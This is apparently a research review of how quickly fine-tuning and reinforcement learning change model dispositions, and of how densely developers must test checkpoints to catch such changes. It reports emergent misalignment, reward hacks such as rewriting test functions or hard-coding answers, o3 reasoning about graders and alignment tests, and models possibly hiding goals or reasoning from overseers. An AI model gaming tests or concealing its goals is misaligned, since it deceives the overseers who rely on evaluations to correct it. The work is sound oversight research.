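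### Late onset in larger models

Schreiber and Goldstein tested far more models but measured each one fewer times. They fine-tuned 12 open models, with 4 billion to 671 billion parameters, on 5,400 examples of insecure code. Each run was a single pass through the data, which took 43 steps at 128 examples per step. For comparison, they trained a second copy of each model on secure code. They then gave both copies 240 unfinished sentences, such as "When my existence is threatened, I would", sampled three completions of each, and had another model score the completions from 0 to 10 for alignment. They counted a model as misaligned if the copy trained on insecure code scored significantly lower than the copy trained on secure code.

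Of the twelve models, only two, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B, became misaligned with both random seeds. Three did with one seed, and six did with neither. The remaining model lacked data for one seed.

In DeepSeek-V3.1, the gap between the two copies stayed near zero until step 8 and then widened sharply, reaching 3.06 points by the end with one seed and 4.42 with the other. By step 8 the model had learned at least 93% of the insecure coding skill. Across all seven misaligned runs, the last checkpoint without a significant difference fell between steps 8 and 36, by which point the models had learned 93% of the task on average. Schreiber and Goldstein conclude that the misalignment comes from continuing to train after the task is nearly learned, and that stopping early avoids it.

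The step numbers are less precise than they look. The researchers say they saved checkpoints every 5 steps, but the steps they list for these seven runs are 8, 12, 24, 28, 32 and 36, all multiples of 4. Their other results include steps 1, 3 and 31, which fit neither spacing. The first significant difference in DeepSeek-V3.1 therefore appeared between step 8 and step 12 or 13. These estimates cover only the start of the change, and the whole rise may have taken much longer, up to the remaining 32 steps or so.

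Other evidence counts against late onset as a general rule. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, varied the learning schedule of one narrow fine-tuning run and found no strong run with better broad alignment at a similar or lower training loss. This result and the late-onset finding can both be true, because a model may write insecure code reliably while its loss is still falling. But they have different implications for how much a developer gives up by stopping early.

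Training on reckless medical advice gave a very different time course in Schreiber and Goldstein's own experiments. All 12 models became misaligned. In 11 of them, the last checkpoint without a significant difference came between steps 1 and 4, and the twelfth differed significantly at every checkpoint. Some of this speed probably comes from the models learning the task, since the test sentences also concern harm and human safety. As in Park and colleagues' work, though, bad medical advice changed behaviour within the first few steps or tens of steps.

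When a change first appears also depends on what the tester measures. In one run of DeepSeek-V3.1-Base, the version without instruction training, truthfulness began to fall at around step 3, but the alignment score did not change significantly until after step 36. A developer who tested only the alignment score at steps 4 and 36 would have found no significant change either time, even though the model had become less truthful in between.

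### Cycles of bad and good advice

The changes described so far lasted to the end of training or close to it. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) tested how easily such changes reverse. They trained Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on risky financial advice, then safe advice, then risky advice again, and also ran the opposite order. Each phase lasted about 700 steps. They tested checkpoints on eight harmless questions, with 50 answers to each, and counted an answer as misaligned if a judge scored it below 30 out of 100 for alignment and above 50 for coherence.

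The misalignment rate jumped when training on the risky data began, and most of the misalignment had gone by step 5 of the safe phase, after only 40 examples. Rao and colleagues give a batch size of 2, which would make 10 examples in five steps. Forty examples would mean 8 per step, which also fits the length of a phase, since 700 steps of 8 examples is 5,600, close to the 6,000 in the dataset.

At first the recovery seemed permanent, because a second round of risky advice did not bring the misalignment back. The researchers then noticed that the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When they matched the lengths, the model could become misaligned again after it had recovered. They attribute most of the near-immediate recovery to the difference in length. It is less clear how much matching the lengths slowed the recovery, because they still describe the length-matched model as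 realigning soon. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* reports a slower recovery in a different model, where about 35 steps of training on secure code brought the main misalignment measure back down, and some other measures took much longer.

Of these experiments, the cycles come closest to showing a passing excursion, although the researchers caused it deliberately by changing the data. When the phases ran good, bad, good, someone who tested only at the end of each good phase would have found an aligned model both times, 1,400 steps apart, even though the model had trained on risky advice for about 700 of those steps. The confusion over answer length doesn't affect this point, because the tester would have found an aligned model both times whatever caused the recovery.

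Rao and colleagues also looked for an internal sign of the change. They report that Turner and colleagues (2025) had found a sharp transition between aligned and misaligned regimes, visible in the small set of weights (the adapter) that fine-tuning adds to the model. To look for the same transition, they took the adapter's position at each training step and compared the direction to its position five steps earlier with the direction to its position five steps later. If the adapter moves in a straight line, these directions are opposite and their cosine similarity is −1, while a similarity of +1 means the adapter has turned back on itself.

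In the first phase the similarity spiked at about step 200, but the spike did not correspond to the misalignment rate, and it did not recur in later phases. The adapter's path bent back and forth whether the model was getting better or worse. The size of the gradients was not a reliable signal either. A developer who used these quantities to decide when to test would have tested heavily around step 200 and had little reason to test when the model changed.

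This suggests that the shape of the path through parameter space is a poor guide without information about how the movement affects behaviour. Other internal measures could still be useful. Nghiem and colleagues had much more success with activation directions chosen for their connection to alignment.

### Steps, examples and fractions of a run

The table compares the three changes whose timing is known most precisely. Park and colleagues' longer runs had 281 checkpoints, one every two steps, so they lasted about 560 steps. If the medical runs were the longer ones and made a single pass through the data, each step used about 18 examples.

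| Change | Steps | Examples | Share of the run | Spacing that could miss it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malice rises on medical data (Park and colleagues) | About 6 | About 110 | About 1% | 6 steps or more |
| First significant misalignment in DeepSeek-V3.1 (Schreiber and Goldstein) | 4 or 5 | 512 or 640 | 9–12% | 4 or 5 steps or more |
| Misalignment falls on longer safe answers (Rao and colleagues) | At most 5 | 40 | Under 1% of a phase | 5 steps or more |

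"Miss" here means having no measurement while the change was under way. The rows describe a large rise, the first detectable difference, and a recovery due in large part to answer length. Because these are different events, the similar numbers of steps are partly a coincidence and partly a result of how often the researchers tested.

The speed of these changes differs by a factor of ten or more, whether measured in examples or as a share of the run. This is a problem for any rule that spaces tests by a fixed fraction of training. Ten evenly spaced tests would fall about every 4 steps in the insecure-code runs and every 56 steps in the medical run. In the medical run, the first test after the start would come about 40 steps after the model's malice appeared.

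Saving a copy every 100 steps would be far too coarse here, although it would give about a dozen copies during the transition that produces induction heads. Schreiber and Goldstein's entire fine-tuning run took well under 100 steps, so it would fit between two saved copies. If the harmful training continued, the next test would still reveal any of these onsets, but too late for the developer to stop the change early.

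The 6-step rise and the 5-step recovery together take 11 steps. With the 35-step recovery, the total is 41. These figures come from different models and datasets, so the sums are only a rough guide, but a full rise and recovery could plausibly happen between tested checkpoints 50 steps apart if the training data changed partway through.

Schreiber and Goldstein ran into the spacing problem with GPT-4o. OpenAI's fine-tuning service returned only the final model, so they tried training on one piece of the data at a time and testing after each piece. They couldn't measure any change with small pieces, and with large ones the transition happened between tests, so they gave up looking for a suitable size.

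### Why a non-significant difference is not a bound

Schreiber and Goldstein call a checkpoint safe when the difference between the two copies of the model has a p-value of at least 0.05. Such data are reasonably compatible with no difference, but they may also be compatible with a large one. To justify the interpolation premise at a tested checkpoint, a developer needs the much stronger result that the upper end of the plausible range for the difference is below the tolerance e.

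Their own figures show the difference. With one seed, DeepSeek-V3.1-Base ended training 1.34 points less aligned than its comparison copy, with a p-value of 0.205, so they did not count it as misaligned. Qwen3-235B ended 1.02 points less aligned, with a p-value below 0.001, so they counted it as misaligned. DeepSeek-V3.1-Base had the larger estimated change but passed because its measurement was noisier. Its p-value implies a 95% confidence interval of about −0.7 to +3.4 points for this gap, which includes the 3.06-point fall of DeepSeek-V3.1 in one of the clearest cases of misalignment.

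A steady change can also seem to start late because the early differences are too small to be statistically significant. Suppose misalignment grows linearly from 0 to 1 point over 40 steps, and each comparison has a standard error of 0.3 points. The difference will typically become significant at about 0.6 points, around step 24. With four times as many independent answers, the standard error halves and the same change becomes significant around step 12, although in both cases the model began to change at the first step.

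This objection is weaker for DeepSeek-V3.1. If its gap had grown linearly to 3.06 points, it would have been about 0.6 points at step 8, but Schreiber and Goldstein show it close to zero there. For the models with smaller final gaps, the size of the test could explain part of the apparent delay.

They searched backwards from the final checkpoint until they found one without a significant difference. If a model had become misaligned, recovered (or appeared to by chance), and then become misaligned again, this search would stop at the checkpoint in the middle, which would be reported as the last safe one. The method is a sensible way to look for a model worth keeping, but it cannot show that every earlier checkpoint was safe.

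A model can also change in ways that those prompts don't reveal, however accurately its responses to them are measured. Schreiber and Goldstein took early-stopped versions of two models and added instructions designed to bring out bad behaviour. Under three of these instructions, the early-stopped Qwen3-235B gave misaligned completions 43–48% of the time, compared with 52–53% for the fully trained version and 21–27% for the version trained on secure code. Stopping early had apparently hidden much of the change in this model. The result for DeepSeek-V3.1 was more reassuring. When told to be evil, its early-stopped version gave misaligned completions 45% of the time, closer to the secure-code version's 36% than to the fully trained version's 74%.

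The models were instructed to be evil, so these rates don't measure their ordinary behaviour. The Qwen result is still worrying for interpolation, because a developer could find no significant difference at a checkpoint where training had already made much of the underlying change, as happened with the hidden progress in grokking.

Li and colleagues added one or a few random tokens to the end of each of eight standard questions, which left their meaning largely unchanged, and found large differences in how malicious the fine-tuned models' answers were. A test that uses one wording of each question can therefore miss misalignment that other wordings would reveal, however many answers the developer samples. Li and colleagues also found that misalignment was strongest on prompts close to the training data, so a developer can partly address this problem by using the original model's activations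 to choose prompts where a change is most likely to appear.

### How far these speeds apply to a production run

All of these experiments made fast change easier to produce than it would be in ordinary training. The misaligned datasets consisted largely or entirely of bad examples, so successive updates pushed the model in a consistent direction. If the speed of change depends on the number of bad examples, then with one bad example in 100, the 6-step rise in the medical run would take about 600 steps. The good examples in between might slow it further or prevent it. But real training data are not always evenly mixed, and a developer who adds a faulty dataset in one block could come close to recreating the experimental conditions for as long as the block lasts.

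Mixing harmful data with harmless data may also change where misalignment appears. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) describes models trained on such mixtures that misbehave mainly when a prompt resembles the harmful data. In one case, harmful fish recipes made up 20% of the data, and the researchers compared the model's answers in marine and ordinary contexts. As they raised the share of insecure code in another mixture, the average misalignment rate in the matching context rose steadily, but on some individual questions it peaked and then fell, or appeared abruptly past a threshold. These comparisons are between finished models, so they don't show how fast anything changed during training. Still, a developer using diluted data should be less reassured by finding no misalignment on general questions.

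The form of the data also has a large effect. When Li and colleagues rewrote bad medical advice as code and insecure code as advice, keeping the content the same, misalignment fell by 52.5% on average. A rehearsal run with data in a slightly different format could therefore badly underestimate the risk.

Small adapters are not a very convincing explanation for the speed. All three studies used LoRA, but *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* reports that researchers have produced emergent misalignment with everything from the smallest adapters to full fine-tuning. Nghiem and colleagues saw activations settle sooner when they updated all the weights. The size of each update probably matters more. Rao and colleagues gave their smallest adapter a scaling factor of 256, which magnifies the effect of each change in its weights.

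The learning rate has a clearer effect. When Schreiber and Goldstein cut GPT-4o's learning rate to 3% of the default, making each update smaller, the final gap in alignment shrank from 2.38 points to 0.56, while the model kept 97.7% of its performance on the coding task. They could test only the finished model, so they could not measure how wide the transition was. Their result is still a reason for developers to test more often when the learning rate is high.

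Whether a model changes at all is harder to predict than how fast it changes. The three models that became misaligned with only one seed are another reason not to rely on a single clean rehearsal. Using a smaller model for the rehearsal adds to the uncertainty. *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* reports that the set of harmful training examples is broadly consistent across models, but that the most influential examples differ between model families and sizes.

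Larger models tended to change more in Schreiber and Goldstein's experiments. The correlation between size and misalignment was 0.67 on insecure code and 0.90 on medical advice. They caution that the first figure covers only 13 models, including GPT-4o, and may depend heavily on the largest ones. Small models can also change quickly, as the 7-billion-parameter model in the medical run did within 20 steps. A developer training a model larger than any of these has reason to expect at least as much change from the same bad data.

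A beyond-episode goal could form much more slowly than the misalignment in these experiments, mainly because the training signal would be less direct. Each bad example here taught the model to give some kind of harmful answer, and broader misalignment followed. A developer is unlikely to have a dataset that teaches a model to care about what happens after its episodes end, so such a goal would have to arise as a side effect of training for something else. But a developer can no longer defend a gap of 50 or 100 steps between tested checkpoints just by saying that dispositions take longer than that to change.

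## How fast reinforcement learning can change what a model pursues

In reinforcement learning, the model generates its own training data, whereas researchers chose the bad examples in advance in the fine-tuning experiments. If one answer in a thousand uses an unusual strategy and earns more reward than the rest, the next update makes that strategy slightly more likely. The next batch then contains more examples of it, so the following update reinforces it more strongly. A strategy can go from almost absent to dominant while the tasks, reward and settings stay the same, so a developer who watches only those would see no reason to test more often.

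Most of the evidence on speed concerns reward hacking, in which a model earns reward by exploiting a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the task. The reward arrives within the episode, so a reward hack is not a beyond-episode goal. But reward hacking develops because it earns reward, unlike the dispositions in the fine-tuning studies.

### Growth with two strategies

Suppose a model has two ways to do a task. It uses the new one with probability p, and the new one earns D more reward on average. Let z be the log-odds of the new strategy, ln(p/(1 − p)). A small increase in z raises p by p(1 − p) times as much, so it raises the average reward by Dp(1 − p) times as much. With learning rate h, gradient ascent gives

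dz/dt = hDp(1 − p).

Converting from z back to p brings in the same factor again:

dp/dt = hDp²(1 − p)².

One factor of p is there because the model rarely samples a rare strategy, so training rarely reinforces it. The other is there because a given change in log-odds barely moves a small probability. Integrating gives the time to go from p₀ to p₁ as (F(p₁) − F(p₀))/(hD), where

F(p) = 2 ln(p/(1 − p)) + 1/(1 − p) − 1/p.

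| Rise in p | Time | Share of the whole |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% to 1% | 905/(hD) | 88% |
| 1% to 10% | 95/(hD) | 9% |
| 10% to 90% | 27/(hD) | Under 3% |

If hD is 0.5, the strategy takes about 2,000 steps to go from 0.1% to 10% of answers, then 53 more to reach 90%. A developer who tests every 100 steps could find it in fewer than 10% of answers at one test and more than 90% at the next. Starting from 0.05% instead would roughly double the time to reach 10% without changing the time from 10% to 90%.

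Log-odds were the natural finer measure in the gradualist's example, where they rose at a constant rate. Here they accelerate too, rising about 250 times faster when p is 50% than when it is 0.1%. Instead, 1/p changes steadily, falling by about hD per step while p is small. Two early measurements of 1/p could in principle predict the take-off, but estimating such small probabilities accurately takes an enormous number of trials.

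### Normalised rewards, exploration and rivals

Many language-model runs use GRPO, which compares each answer's reward with the average for other answers to the same prompt and divides by the spread of those rewards. If the two strategies are the only source of variation, the spread is D√(p(1 − p)). D then cancels, leaving

dp/dt = h(p(1 − p))^(3/2).

The rise from 0.1% to 10% now takes about 58/h, and the rise from 10% to 90% takes about 11/h, or 16% of the total time. The strategy is below 1% for 63% of the total time. Dividing by the spread of rewards also magnifies small advantages, so a strategy with a tiny reward advantage grows as fast as one with a large advantage. If rewards vary a lot for other reasons, that variation determines the spread while the strategy is rare, and growth follows the original equation with D measured relative to the spread.

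Group size matters when most groups contain no example of the strategy. If all the other answers earn the same reward, a group without an example gives no signal, and the average push on the log-odds is about h√(G − 1)p for groups of G answers. Increasing the group size from 16 to 64 answers per prompt then roughly doubles the speed of early growth.

An exploration bonus rewards the model for keeping its choices varied. A common entropy-based version replaces D in the original equation with D + c ln((1 − p)/p), where c is the size of the bonus. If c is a tenth of D, the advantage is 1.7 times as large when p is 0.1%, and the time to reach 10% falls by more than a third. The rise from 10% to 90% takes about as long as it does without the bonus, because the bonus becomes a penalty once p passes 50%.

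When many strategies compete, each one grows according to how far its reward exceeds the current average. A hack that earns 3 points has an advantage of 2 while the average is 1, but only 0.5 once honest answers have raised the average to 2.5. Progress on the real task can therefore slow a hack's growth, and the hack can spread once that progress stalls. A strategy can also spread because it earns more than the original behaviour, then disappear when a better one overtakes it, which would make the change in the model temporary.

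Prime Intellect's *Systematic Reward Hacking and Prime Sprints* (2026) comes close to testing the two-strategy case. The company had a one-billion-parameter Llama model write stories about an ancient forest and secretly rewarded it for using a particular word. The table compares the number of training steps until half the stories contained the word with the predictions of both equations, each scaled to match the result for "copper".

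| Word | Share before training | Steps to 50% | Original equation | Normalised equation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tuesday | 0.16% | Over 100 | 86 | 63 |
| Copper | 0.31% | 45 | 45 | 45 |
| Ocean | 0.47% | 44 | 30 | 36 |
| Midnight | 1.56% | 18 | 10 | 20 |
| Forgotten | 7.81% | 11 | 2 | 8 |

The normalised equation is accurate to within eight steps for every word except "Tuesday". The slow growth of "Tuesday" could be due to groups with no examples or to sampling error. The starting shares are consistent with 1, 2, 3, 10 and 50 occurrences in 640 stories. If they come from those counts, the figure for "Tuesday" is based on a single story, and the true share could be anywhere from about 0.004% to 0.9%.

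Prime Intellect also found that the model learned a hidden reward more slowly when it could also improve on the visible task. In a different writing task with a hidden reward for the word "silver", the model reached 50% after 77 steps when it could improve steadily on seven visible requirements. It took 47 steps when the visible task was trivially easy and 38 when it was practically impossible. A rehearsal on easier or harder tasks could therefore give a wrong estimate of when the take-off happens.

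### Policy churn in game-playing agents

Researchers have underestimated how quickly reinforcement learning can change an agent's choices. In *The Phenomenon of Policy Churn*, Schaul, Barreto and colleagues (2022) studied agents that learn Atari games by estimating the value of every action and usually taking the one with the highest estimate. They asked more than 50 practitioners how many updates it would take for the preferred action to change in 10% of situations. The median answer was 1,000, but it took only one update in a typical run of DQN, a standard algorithm.

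If an agent's preferred action changes in about 10% of situations per update, then over ten million updates it changes about a million times per situation on average. Most of these changes can't have been improvements. In Pong, the preferred action still changed in about 5% of situations per update after the agent's score had stopped improving.

Schaul and colleagues found that churn persisted when they fixed the training data, but fell sharply when they replaced the deep network with a linear one. Each update used a small batch of experience and changed the agent's choices in many situations outside that batch. A follow-up, *Improving Deep Reinforcement Learning by Reducing the Chain Effect* (2024), describes how unintended changes in value estimates and in behaviour each cause more of the other during training.

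The 10% figure does not carry over to language models, because they usually sample from their probabilities during training and their developers often add KL limits or clipping. Churn was also lower when the best action was clearly better than the next best, so many switches were probably between nearly equal options. The finding that an update on one set of inputs can change behaviour on others, including a developer's test prompts, is more likely to carry over.

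### When reward hacking begins

*SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) reports the largest set of measurements, from 325 training runs on programming problems using Qwen3 models with 0.6 and 4 billion parameters. In one environment, the model could replace the function that tested its code, and in another it could hard-code the answers to the example tests. The paper defines the onset of hacking as the first step at which at least half of the sampled answers were hacks.

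A higher hacking rate before training did not reliably mean an earlier onset. Onset also depended on the order of the problems, the learning rate and the number of answers per problem. More answers per problem made onset earlier, as the calculation for small groups predicts. Putting easy problems first also tended to lead to earlier onset, possibly because the hard problems were then grouped late in training, when honest answers earned too little reward to compete with hacking.

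Even runs with identical settings differed in onset. When Deng and colleagues used five full runs to predict the median onset of five more, the average error was 23.5%. A simulator they fitted to ten runs of the smaller model had a lower error, 11.3%, on new recipes for the larger model. For an onset at step 150, those errors are about 35 and 17 steps. A developer could use such a forecast to decide when to test more often, but only for a kind of hack that someone can already recognise and count.

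These onsets mark when a hack takes over, but they don't measure how long it takes to spread. In Prime Intellect's "silver" experiments, the share of answers containing the word rose from almost none to about half in roughly 20 steps. Other hacks spread more slowly. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) covers training in which a grader scores answers against written criteria. Onset varied substantially with the kind of bias in the grader, and the rise was gradual enough that the paper gives each onset as an interval. Rapid spread is therefore common enough to plan for, but not universal.

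In *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026) looked for earlier signs of hacking. They trained a 14-billion-parameter coding model against incomplete tests with three known loopholes. Hacking reached a sustained 25% at about step 164. At each checkpoint, they showed the model a fixed set of hacks and asked whether each solved the task, whether the tests would accept it, and why. Their probe score was the share of hacks for which the model's answers showed that it clearly understood all three points.

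The model's ability to judge correctness passed the researchers' threshold at about step 27, its ability to predict the tests at step 47, and its ability to explain the exploits at step 103. Among checkpoints that hacked less than 5% of the time, those with high probe scores hacked 37% of the time 20 steps later, compared with 5% for those with low scores. Two checkpoints with the same hacking rate can therefore differ greatly in how often they will hack soon after, and the probe is a progress measure that can distinguish them. The probe required the researchers to know the loopholes and have examples of each.

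### Hacks that disappear and return

At about step 180, when the hacking rate was 40%, Beigi and colleagues switched one copy of the model to a complete set of tests. The rate fell to 6% within 20 steps and then to 3%, while the probe score stayed at about 0.73. After 80 steps they brought back the flawed tests, and hacking returned to a sustained 25% in 22 steps. Reaching that level had taken 164 steps in the original run.

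The speed of the return is weaker evidence of a hidden ability than it seems, because the hacking rate started from 3% the second time. The original two-strategy equation predicts that going from 3% to 25% takes about a thirtieth as long as going from 0.1% to 25%. The steady probe score is better evidence because it shows directly that the model could still explain the exploits while hardly using them.

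The measured speeds are fast enough that interpolating between tested checkpoints could miss a change in what the model pursues. If a developer introduced a faulty grader and then fixed it, the rate of a hack could rise from 3% to 25% and fall back to a low level in roughly 40 steps. The model would appear honest in tests before and after, but the later model would be much closer to hacking again than its low rate suggested.

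A similar pattern can arise when the reward stays the same. In *From Rebound to Remedy* (2026), two small models tried to rewrite the test function from the first step of training, but their attempts mostly failed. They went back to solving the problems, then found a different way to rewrite the tests that worked, using print statements that always passed. Both models followed this sequence with five random seeds. Someone who tested them only while they were solving the problems would have missed both the earlier attempts and the later success.

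### Reasoning about graders during training

Reward hacking experiments use small models and planted flaws, but *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, 2026) examines a frontier model, OpenAI's o3. It covers checkpoints from part of o3's reinforcement learning, before any safety training. The paper uses "metagaming" to mean reasoning about scoring or oversight outside the task's scenario, such as whether hidden tests will run after the model submits its code.

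Apollo Research and OpenAI first described this experimental run in September 2025. During the run, the share of answers on alignment tests in which the model said it was in an alignment test rose from 2% to 20.6%. The run included no training on alignment tests. On tests of ability, this share stayed at zero, while metagaming in the broader sense rose on both kinds of test. Longer reasoning does not explain the increase, because metagaming also rose in a test where reasoning length stayed about the same.

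The two percentages come from the beginning and end of a long stretch of training, so they show the direction of the change but not how fast it happened. They also measure what the model wrote about, which did not predict its actions in any simple way. In a test where the model could give a safety board false copies of its earlier answers, it reasoned more and more about oversight, but its rate of misbehaviour ended close to where it started. Successful reward hacking in the training environments stayed very rare throughout. A developer who tracked only misbehaviour would have seen little change while the model's reasoning about its graders changed a great deal.

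*Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models act on such beliefs by changing the beliefs directly. The researchers fine-tuned one copy of a checkpoint on invented documents in which graders reward one coding style and the developer prefers another. They fine-tuned a second copy on documents with the preferences reversed. If each copy then favours the style rewarded by the graders in its documents, the size of the difference between the copies' code measures how much the model's behaviour depends on its beliefs about what earns reward.

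This gap tended to grow during o3's reinforcement learning, while sensitivity to what users or the developer wanted stayed small when the comparison didn't include a grader. The method also gave the expected result on a model that Redwood Research had trained to hack rewards, where the average gap rose from 33 to 86 percentage points.

Højmark and colleagues then used documents about honesty. In one test, the model had promised a supervisor not to use a restricted tool that it needed for the task. The early checkpoint behaved similarly whichever set of documents it had read, but the late checkpoint's honesty depended heavily on whether it believed that graders reward honesty. If both checkpoints had believed this, they could have scored the same on an ordinary honesty test, and interpolating between their scores would have missed that the reason for being honest had changed.

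### From reward in this episode to reward in later ones

Some researchers argue that training could easily turn a model that wants reward only in the current episode into one that wants reward for every future copy of itself, and so has a goal that extends beyond the episode. They reason that both models pursue reward and differ only in whose reward counts. The first model might need only a broader idea of what "itself" includes, extending from one conversation to everything that runs on the same parameters. By contrast, a model that wants gold coins during the episode would need a new goal to start wanting paperclips.

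Training may do little to oppose this change. If episodes never affect one another, both models take the same actions and earn the same reward. In the two-strategy model, D is then zero, so selection favours neither strategy, but their balance can still drift as a side effect of other updates. The growth equation doesn't limit the speed of this drift because it describes only growth caused by reward.

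If episodes do affect one another, the two models can behave differently. Suppose several copies of a coding model work on the same project, and training scores each copy only on its own part. A copy that cares about all of their rewards might neglect its part to help another, and so earn less reward. D is then negative for the broader goal, so training pushes against that goal. The model might lose the goal, or it might learn to avoid acting on it during training so that the goal survives.

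One objection to the whole argument is that goals that sound similar can be far apart in a network. The measurements on o3 show that reward-seeking grew, but they don't show whose reward the model was seeking, and no published experiment measures how large an update would turn one version of the goal into the other. Also, if a small update can broaden the goal, another small update can narrow it again, so the argument gives more reason to expect brief changes than a lasting one.

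The usual measurements would not reveal such an excursion even at the right checkpoint. Højmark and colleagues state that their definition covers both models that value a grader's approval for its own sake and models that seek it to protect some other aim, such as gaining influence later. A model that wants reward only now and one that wants it for all its copies could both show a large gap. A steady result across checkpoints would therefore not show whether the model had changed from one of these goals to the other.

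The gold-coin trade could distinguish them if the developer offered reward instead of coins, for instance by letting the model give up some reward now so that later copies get more. But a model that seeks reward already has to reason about how its graders work, which is a large part of situational awareness. So the last trusted checkpoint may come before the model seeks reward in any sense, and every test that could detect the broader goal would then come too late to be trusted.

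### Early traces in training transcripts

Reinforcement learning can't reinforce a strategy until the model has tried it, and the training software can store every answer the model produces, including those from steps between saved checkpoints. A strategy that spreads because it earns reward should therefore usually appear in the transcripts before it becomes common.

Under the original two-strategy equation, a model that gives N answers per step uses the new strategy about 2.3N/(hD) times while that strategy's probability rises from 0.1% to 1%. The runs by Deng and colleagues averaged about 257 answers per step. At that rate, with hD equal to 1, the transcripts would contain nearly 600 examples of the strategy before it reached 1%. The models that tried to rewrite their tests are a real example, because their attempts appeared in the record from the first step, long before the strategy worked.

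This is a good reply for strategies that look different from honest work. It is weaker for motives, because a model that pursues reward only now can produce the same transcript as one that pursues it for all future copies. Written reasoning helps to some extent. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026), a review from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), cites Thaman's finding that 72% of reward-hacking episodes included an explicit rationale. The other 28% would have to be detected from the model's actions. When Beigi and colleagues questioned their model directly, about a third of the exploit reasoning they found was missing from what the model had written during training.

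Over training, words such as "watchers" and "scoreboard" in o3's reasoning increasingly came to mean oversight or scoring outside the task, which Schoen and Nitishinskaya noticed only through extensive manual reading. Between the late reinforcement learning checkpoint and the released model, metagaming on a test about falsifying logs fell from 54.9% to 2.7%, and misbehaviour from 95.2% to 0.7%. They could not yet rule out that the model had merely stopped writing such reasoning down.

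## How many checkpoints and trials an interpolation needs

Researchers have timed changes that last from a few training steps to many thousands, so no single spacing between tests suits every run. But for any spacing, a developer can work out which changes the tests would probably miss.

### The chance that a test falls inside an excursion

Suppose a developer tests every d steps, and a temporary excursion lasts w steps and starts at a time unrelated to the schedule. The chance that a test falls inside the excursion is w/d, or 1 if w is at least d. With a test every 500 steps, the developer has a 4% chance of catching a 20-step excursion. Testing twice as often raises this only to 8%, and a 95% chance requires a test about every 21 steps. If the run contained ten such excursions at unrelated times, the developer would have about a 34% chance of catching at least one. Sparse testing is therefore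 better for detecting general instability in a run than for ruling out a single excursion.

The formula fails if the timing of the excursion is related to the testing schedule. For Rao and colleagues' alternating phases of safe and risky advice, the formula would put the chance of a test falling in a risky phase at 50%, but someone who always tested at the end of a safe phase would have had no chance. Developers can avoid this problem by running the first test at a random step among the first d, then testing every d steps. Any excursion shorter than d then has a w/d chance of detection, whenever it happens.

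### Locating a lasting switch

A lasting switch is still present at the next test, so even widely spaced tests will fall on either side of it. The developer can then find it by bisection, repeatedly testing the middle of the gap and keeping the half whose two ends behave differently. Each test halves the interval, so a gap of 1,024 steps takes about 10 tests. If the developer saved a copy only every 64 steps, the search ends after 4 tests, with the switch narrowed down to a 64-step interval.

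The individual tests must be reliable, because if each had a 5% chance of being wrong, all ten would be right only 60% of the time. The error rate is easy to reduce when the change is large, since 20 trials are enough to distinguish a rate of 1% from a rate of 50% with an error of about 0.1%. If the behaviour appeared, disappeared and reappeared within the gap, bisection would find one of the three changes, but not necessarily the first. Bisection also fails if the model starts to hide the behaviour partway through, because not finding the behaviour at a checkpoint would no longer mean that the switch came later.

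Bisection needs saved copies of the model from between the two tested checkpoints. Schreiber and Goldstein recommend that companies selling fine-tuning give customers access to intermediate checkpoints. A developer without such copies could try to recreate them by restarting training from an earlier checkpoint. Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (*Pythia*, 2023) released tools for reconstructing the exact order of their training data, and they retrained the last 7% and 21% of some runs with altered text. In reinforcement learning, the developer would also have to store the answers that the model trained on.

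### Trials at each checkpoint

A test that falls inside an excursion can still miss it if the behaviour is rare. If the true rate is p, the chance of seeing no occurrences in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for p gives a 95% upper limit of about

p = 3/n.

Microsoft's *Building a Unified Inline Code Editing Model for GitHub Copilot* (2026) reports a survey in which none of the 25 users who answered thought that the quality of the tool's suggestions had declined. The exact upper limit on the share who would think so is 11.3%, and the approximation gives 12%. A developer needs about 3,000 trials without an occurrence to bring the limit down to 0.1%. A single occurrence in those trials would raise the limit to about 0.16%.

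The limit applies to the average rate over the test prompts. Sampling each of 30 prompts 100 times gives 3,000 trials but little information about how the model would respond to other prompts.

For 50 checkpoints, the developer may want 50 upper limits that are all correct at once with 95% confidence. The simplest method allows each limit a 0.1% chance of error instead of 5%, so that the chances of error add up to at most 5%. The number of trials needed at each checkpoint is then

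n = ln(50/0.05)/0.001,

or about 6,900, which makes 345,000 in all. The number per checkpoint grows slowly as the developer adds checkpoints. With 500, it would be about 9,200, although the total would rise to 4.6 million.

A weaker claim needs fewer trials. Suppose the developer decides in advance to claim only that the behaviour's rate is below 0.1% at every tested checkpoint, and to drop the whole claim if the behaviour occurs even once at any checkpoint. If any checkpoint's rate were above 0.1%, that checkpoint alone would have at most a 5% chance of completing 3,000 trials without showing the behaviour. So 3,000 trials per checkpoint are enough, or 150,000 in all. To bound only the average rate across the 50 checkpoints at 0.1%, the developer needs 60 trials at each, but one checkpoint could then have a rate as high as 5%.

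None of these figures covers the steps between the tested checkpoints. Ky (2026), in *Loss-Parameterized Fisher Width Along Learning Trajectories*, proves a result with the same limitation for logistic regression, a much simpler model that sorts data into two classes. Ky estimates the Fisher information, which describes how sensitive a model's predictions are to its parameters, and a corollary bounds the error of these estimates at N recorded checkpoints simultaneously. The number of evaluation examples needed for a useful bound grows with log(N/δ), where δ is the permitted chance of error, as in the calculation for 50 checkpoints.

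Ky's proof lets the developer reuse the same evaluation examples at every checkpoint, provided none came from the training data. But Ky states that the guarantee covers only the finite set of recorded checkpoints, not the whole path of training. Even for logistic regression, a guarantee about the untested versions would need a separate argument about how far the quantity can move between recorded checkpoints.

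### Many small tests or a few large ones

With a fixed number of trials, testing more checkpoints means giving each one fewer trials. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) used 1,000 answers to each of 56 questions in its full test, but only 10 answers to each in tests during training. If no answers were misaligned, the upper limit on the rate of misaligned answers would be about 0.005% for the full test and about 0.5% for the reduced one.

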